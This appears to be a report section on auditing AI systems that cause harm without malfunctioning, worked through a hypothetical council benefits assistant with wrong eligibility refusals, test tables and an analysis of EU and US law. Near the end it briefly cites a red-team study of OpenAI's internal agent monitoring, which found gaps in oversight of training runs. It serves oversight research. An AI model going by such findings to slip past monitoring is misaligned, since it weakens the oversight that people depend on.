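Suppose a team wants to build an assistant that advises on welfare benefits. If the assistant only has to find the right official web page, moderate accuracy is enough, because a wrong page wastes a minute of the user's time. If it tells people whether they qualify, it has to be nearly perfect, because someone wrongly told "no" may give up money she needs and never learn of the mistake. The best model scored 76.93 per cent in October on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests help with US food benefits. The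 team could reasonably build the page finder, but should redesign or restrict the version that judges eligibility.

This check takes little effort, but its results depend on judgement, and a team that wants to build a system will be tempted to overestimate how well the system will perform. There is also little evidence that the method works. Saxena and colleagues tried it on six case studies, which can't show whether teams that use the grids cause less harm than teams that don't.

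### An audit of a benefits assistant

Suppose the team builds the assistant anyway and sells it to a local council, where 50,000 residents use it each year. The supplier measures its accuracy at 92 per cent, above the contract's requirement of 90 per cent, and knows of no faults in the software. All figures for this council are invented.

The auditors first collect every description of what the assistant is for. The contract specifies answers to questions about eight benefits, in English, based on official guidance. The council's website invites residents to "find out what you can claim". That is a broader promise than the contract's, because someone who asks about one benefit may qualify for another she has never heard of. The operating domain is also unclear, because nothing stops residents from asking about a ninth benefit or writing in Polish.

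Next, the auditors ask residents and welfare advisers what people need. A woman whom the assistant wrongly tells that she can claim may waste an evening on a form, but if it wrongly tells her that she can't, she may lose thousands of pounds and has no reason to check. The specification is insufficient because the accuracy score gives the two errors equal weight, and the auditors have found this without running a test.

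They then list other potential insufficiencies, with a condition that might trigger each one:

| Potential insufficiency | Kind | Possible triggering condition |
|---|---|---|
| The answer starts with the general rule and gives the exception later | Specification | A resident reads only the first line |
| The assistant doesn't ask for missing facts | Specification | A resident forgets to mention a partner |
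| The assistant works from a weekly copy of the guidance | Specification | A rule changed yesterday |
| The model loses track when one exception depends on another | Performance | A student has a child and lives with someone who already claims |

The auditors can draw on existing lists of hazards and on real incidents. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) extends the carmakers' idea of intended functionality to AI in general, and its list of hazards begins with a poorly specified operating domain. *New GOV.UK chatbot*, by LITRG, a British group that works on tax for people on low incomes, describes an answer from the government's assistant about a charge on winter fuel payments. The first line was right only for someone whose pension was their sole income. The answer later recommended checking total income, but a hurried reader could have stopped before that.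 Someone marking the whole answer might well have counted it as correct. The government's tests had put the assistant's accuracy at 90 per cent.

The auditors search for triggering conditions by taking anonymous cases from advisers' files and changing one fact at a time. A large set of standard questions would not be enough. The Open Data Institute tested leading models on more than 22,000 computer-generated questions about British public services, such as how to apply for Universal Credit. Questions like that one cover the services well but contain no personal details that could make an exception apply.

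The auditors also have to test the particular model that the council uses. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply eligibility rules, included the English-language requirement for British citizenship, which people can meet by several routes. All the leading models it tested scored 100 per cent on this requirement, but the smaller GPT-5-nano scored 48.8 per cent. A supplier that switched to a small model to save money could turn a harmless question into a triggering condition.

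The auditors' own test confirms the supplier's figure, but the average hides a weakness:

| Cases | Questions | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general rule applies | 1,800 | 1,728 | 96% |
| An exception applies | 200 | 112 | 56% |
| **All** | **2,000** | **1,840** | **92%** |

They also put each exception case to the assistant in five different wordings, because Google's *Humanity's First Exam* showed that models that do well on a single try can be much less consistent. The assistant gets all five right in only 60 of the 200 cases.

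Of the 88 wrong answers about exceptions, 66 tell people who qualify that they don't. If a tenth of the council's users are in such a situation, about 1,650 of them a year will get a wrong "no":

$$50{,}000\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{66}{200}=1{,}650$$

If one in five of them then gives up a claim worth £3,000 a year, residents lose almost £1 million in annual benefits.

The same mistake harms some people more than others. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates how likely an answer is to harm a particular user on a scale from 1 to 7, so advice to take on a large debt scores worse if the user has no income. *SHARP* (2026) summarises a model's harm with statistics that give more weight to the worst cases than an average does. But its judges are three language models, which could overlook the same exception as the assistant, so human advisers should check at least a sample of the ratings.

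The council has two safeguards, and the auditors test both. The assistant tells residents to confirm its answers with an adviser, so the auditors watch 100 volunteers read an answer whose second paragraph corrects its first line. Forty stop reading before reaching the correction. Advisers also use the assistant themselves. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers with factual questions when it was accurate, but the council also needs to know what its advisers do when the assistant is wrong. The auditors therefore plant wrong answers in a training exercise and count how many the advisers correct.

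The auditors then ask where the 90 per cent requirement came from. The supplier suggested it because its previous product had scored 91, and nobody consulted the residents. The auditors can't decide for the council how much risk is acceptable, but they can tell it that the current criterion allows about 1,650 wrong refusals a year. The council might instead require the assistant to turn away fewer than 1 in 1,000 people who qualify. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the assistant would have to get through about 3,000 suitable test cases without an error. The auditors should also test the council's telephone helpline on the same cases. If its staff make more mistakes than the assistant, switching off the assistant could leave residents worse off.

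A sensible fix would let the assistant answer "you may qualify" or refer people to an adviser, but not rule out a claim on its own. A conventional program could rule out claims instead. *Confidently Wrong* compares language models with such a program, which turns eligibility rules into formal constraints. The program can apply a chain of exceptions reliably, but somebody still has to write the rules correctly and get the right facts from the resident.

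After the repair, the council can't rely on complaints to reveal the remaining errors, because people who wrongly believe they don't qualify seldom complain. Ordinary usage figures won't reveal them either. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that two trials with over 10,000 people measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and user trust. The council would also have to find out whether people got the money they were entitled to. With residents' consent, advisers could recheck a random sample of those the assistant had discouraged. The auditors and the council should agree in advance on what will reopen the audit, such as a new model, a change in the benefit rules or a certain number of errors in the sample. Otherwise, the council may not look again until someone outside forces it to, as regulators did when they reopened the question of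 Waymo's school-bus repair.

### What laws and agreements require

No current law requires this whole audit, but several laws cover harm from systems without faults.

The EU AI Act requires providers of *high-risk* systems, including software that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, to assess risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must consider the system's *intended purpose*, which includes the uses described in their instructions and advertising, as well as *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. These duties apply whether or not the system malfunctions. Article 82 also lets authorities demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

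These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives a standards committee time to finish its work. Authorities will presume that a provider who follows the published standards complies with the corresponding duties, so it matters a great deal whether those standards address poor specifications.

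Most providers of stand-alone systems will be able to assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. The council's assistant may not count as high-risk, because it advises residents and leaves the decision to officials. If it did, the council would have to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before using it, describing who could be affected, how the assistant might harm them and who would supervise it. This assessment covers much of the comparison with residents' needs, but a council could complete it without testing any of the assistant's answers.

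The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given how it can be expected to be used, so a system can meet its specification and still be defective. Companies have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could matter for triggering conditions that nobody had thought of. The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a resident who lost only money because of bad advice.

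US product liability law makes a distinction similar to the one between faults and functional insufficiencies. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the intended design. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. Courts in some states instead ask whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under either test, a claimant can win even if the product worked as designed. Courts are still deciding when an AI assistant counts as a product, and people who lose only money usually have to rely on other laws.

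Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, under a voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before anyone has settled what they should check. Whether the audits cover harm from systems that work as designed will depend on those standards. An auditor who only checks that a company follows its own controls could approve controls that overlook an important danger.

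Anthropic and OpenAI have let assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic describes giving six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Assessors with this much access can examine how a company chose an objective or a limit, so they could find a bad specification that nobody would call a fault. However, these agreements don't require them to examine how the models are used in a council's benefits service, where much of the harm would depend on local rules and the people using it.

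### Objections to such an audit

There is no agreed limit on how often a benefits assistant may be wrong, so any pass mark would be partly arbitrary, and developers would aim for it. *Auditing Work* and *Null Compliance* report both problems with the 0.8 threshold in US hiring. But having no threshold hasn't protected job seekers in New York, where an employer can publish a very poor ratio and keep using the tool. If a council has to publish its limit, who chose it and how many people it allows the assistant to turn away, the council at least has to defend the choice. Setting the limit before the test also prevents the supplier from choosing one to fit its product's results.

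Limited access to data is a more practical obstacle. In New York, the law applies to the employer, but the company that sells the tool often holds the data. One auditor in *Auditing Work* had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data, and another found that a client without data on gender had assumed equal numbers of men and women.

Without a company's help, outsiders can still read its advertising, interview the people affected and ask the assistant thousands of questions. Solarova and colleagues recommend creating simulated users and recording how a platform treats them, which would show what happens to a child who lies about her age. These methods can't reveal problems in a company's internal arrangements. For example, researchers from METR and Redwood Research found during three weeks of deep access that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, as METR reported in *Red-Teaming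 OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026).

Auditors also depend on the companies that pay them. After FTI Consulting criticised X, the company hired a different auditor, BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X may have had other reasons, but the change could still give auditors an incentive to avoid criticising their clients. A regulator could weaken this incentive by choosing the auditor and collecting the fee from the company. Publishing the test cases would also help, because other people could then repeat the work, as the comptroller did in New York. Neither measure would ensure that an auditor is competent, and one chosen by the regulator could still accept the company's definitions.

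The hardest objection to the category is that, after almost any harm, someone can say the developers should have specified that it mustn't happen. If every bad outcome proves a gap in the specification, the category explains nothing and developers can't know what to fix.

An auditor can narrow the category by requiring an account of the insufficiency, the condition that triggers it, what the system then does and whom this harms. The account must also identify a change to the system or its permitted use that would have made the harm less likely. The wrong "no" to a student with a child meets this test, but a benefit too small to live on doesn't, because no change to the assistant would raise it. The auditor should judge blame separately, since the developers may have had no reasonable way to discover the insufficiency.

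Some cases will remain disputed. If the assistant works so well that the council closes its advice office, residents who can't use a computer lose their source of advice. The assistant's answers are all correct, and a better model would only make the closure more tempting. Hoffmann's term "integration harm" fits this harm better than "functional insufficiency". The auditor would have to address the recommendation to the council rather than the supplier.
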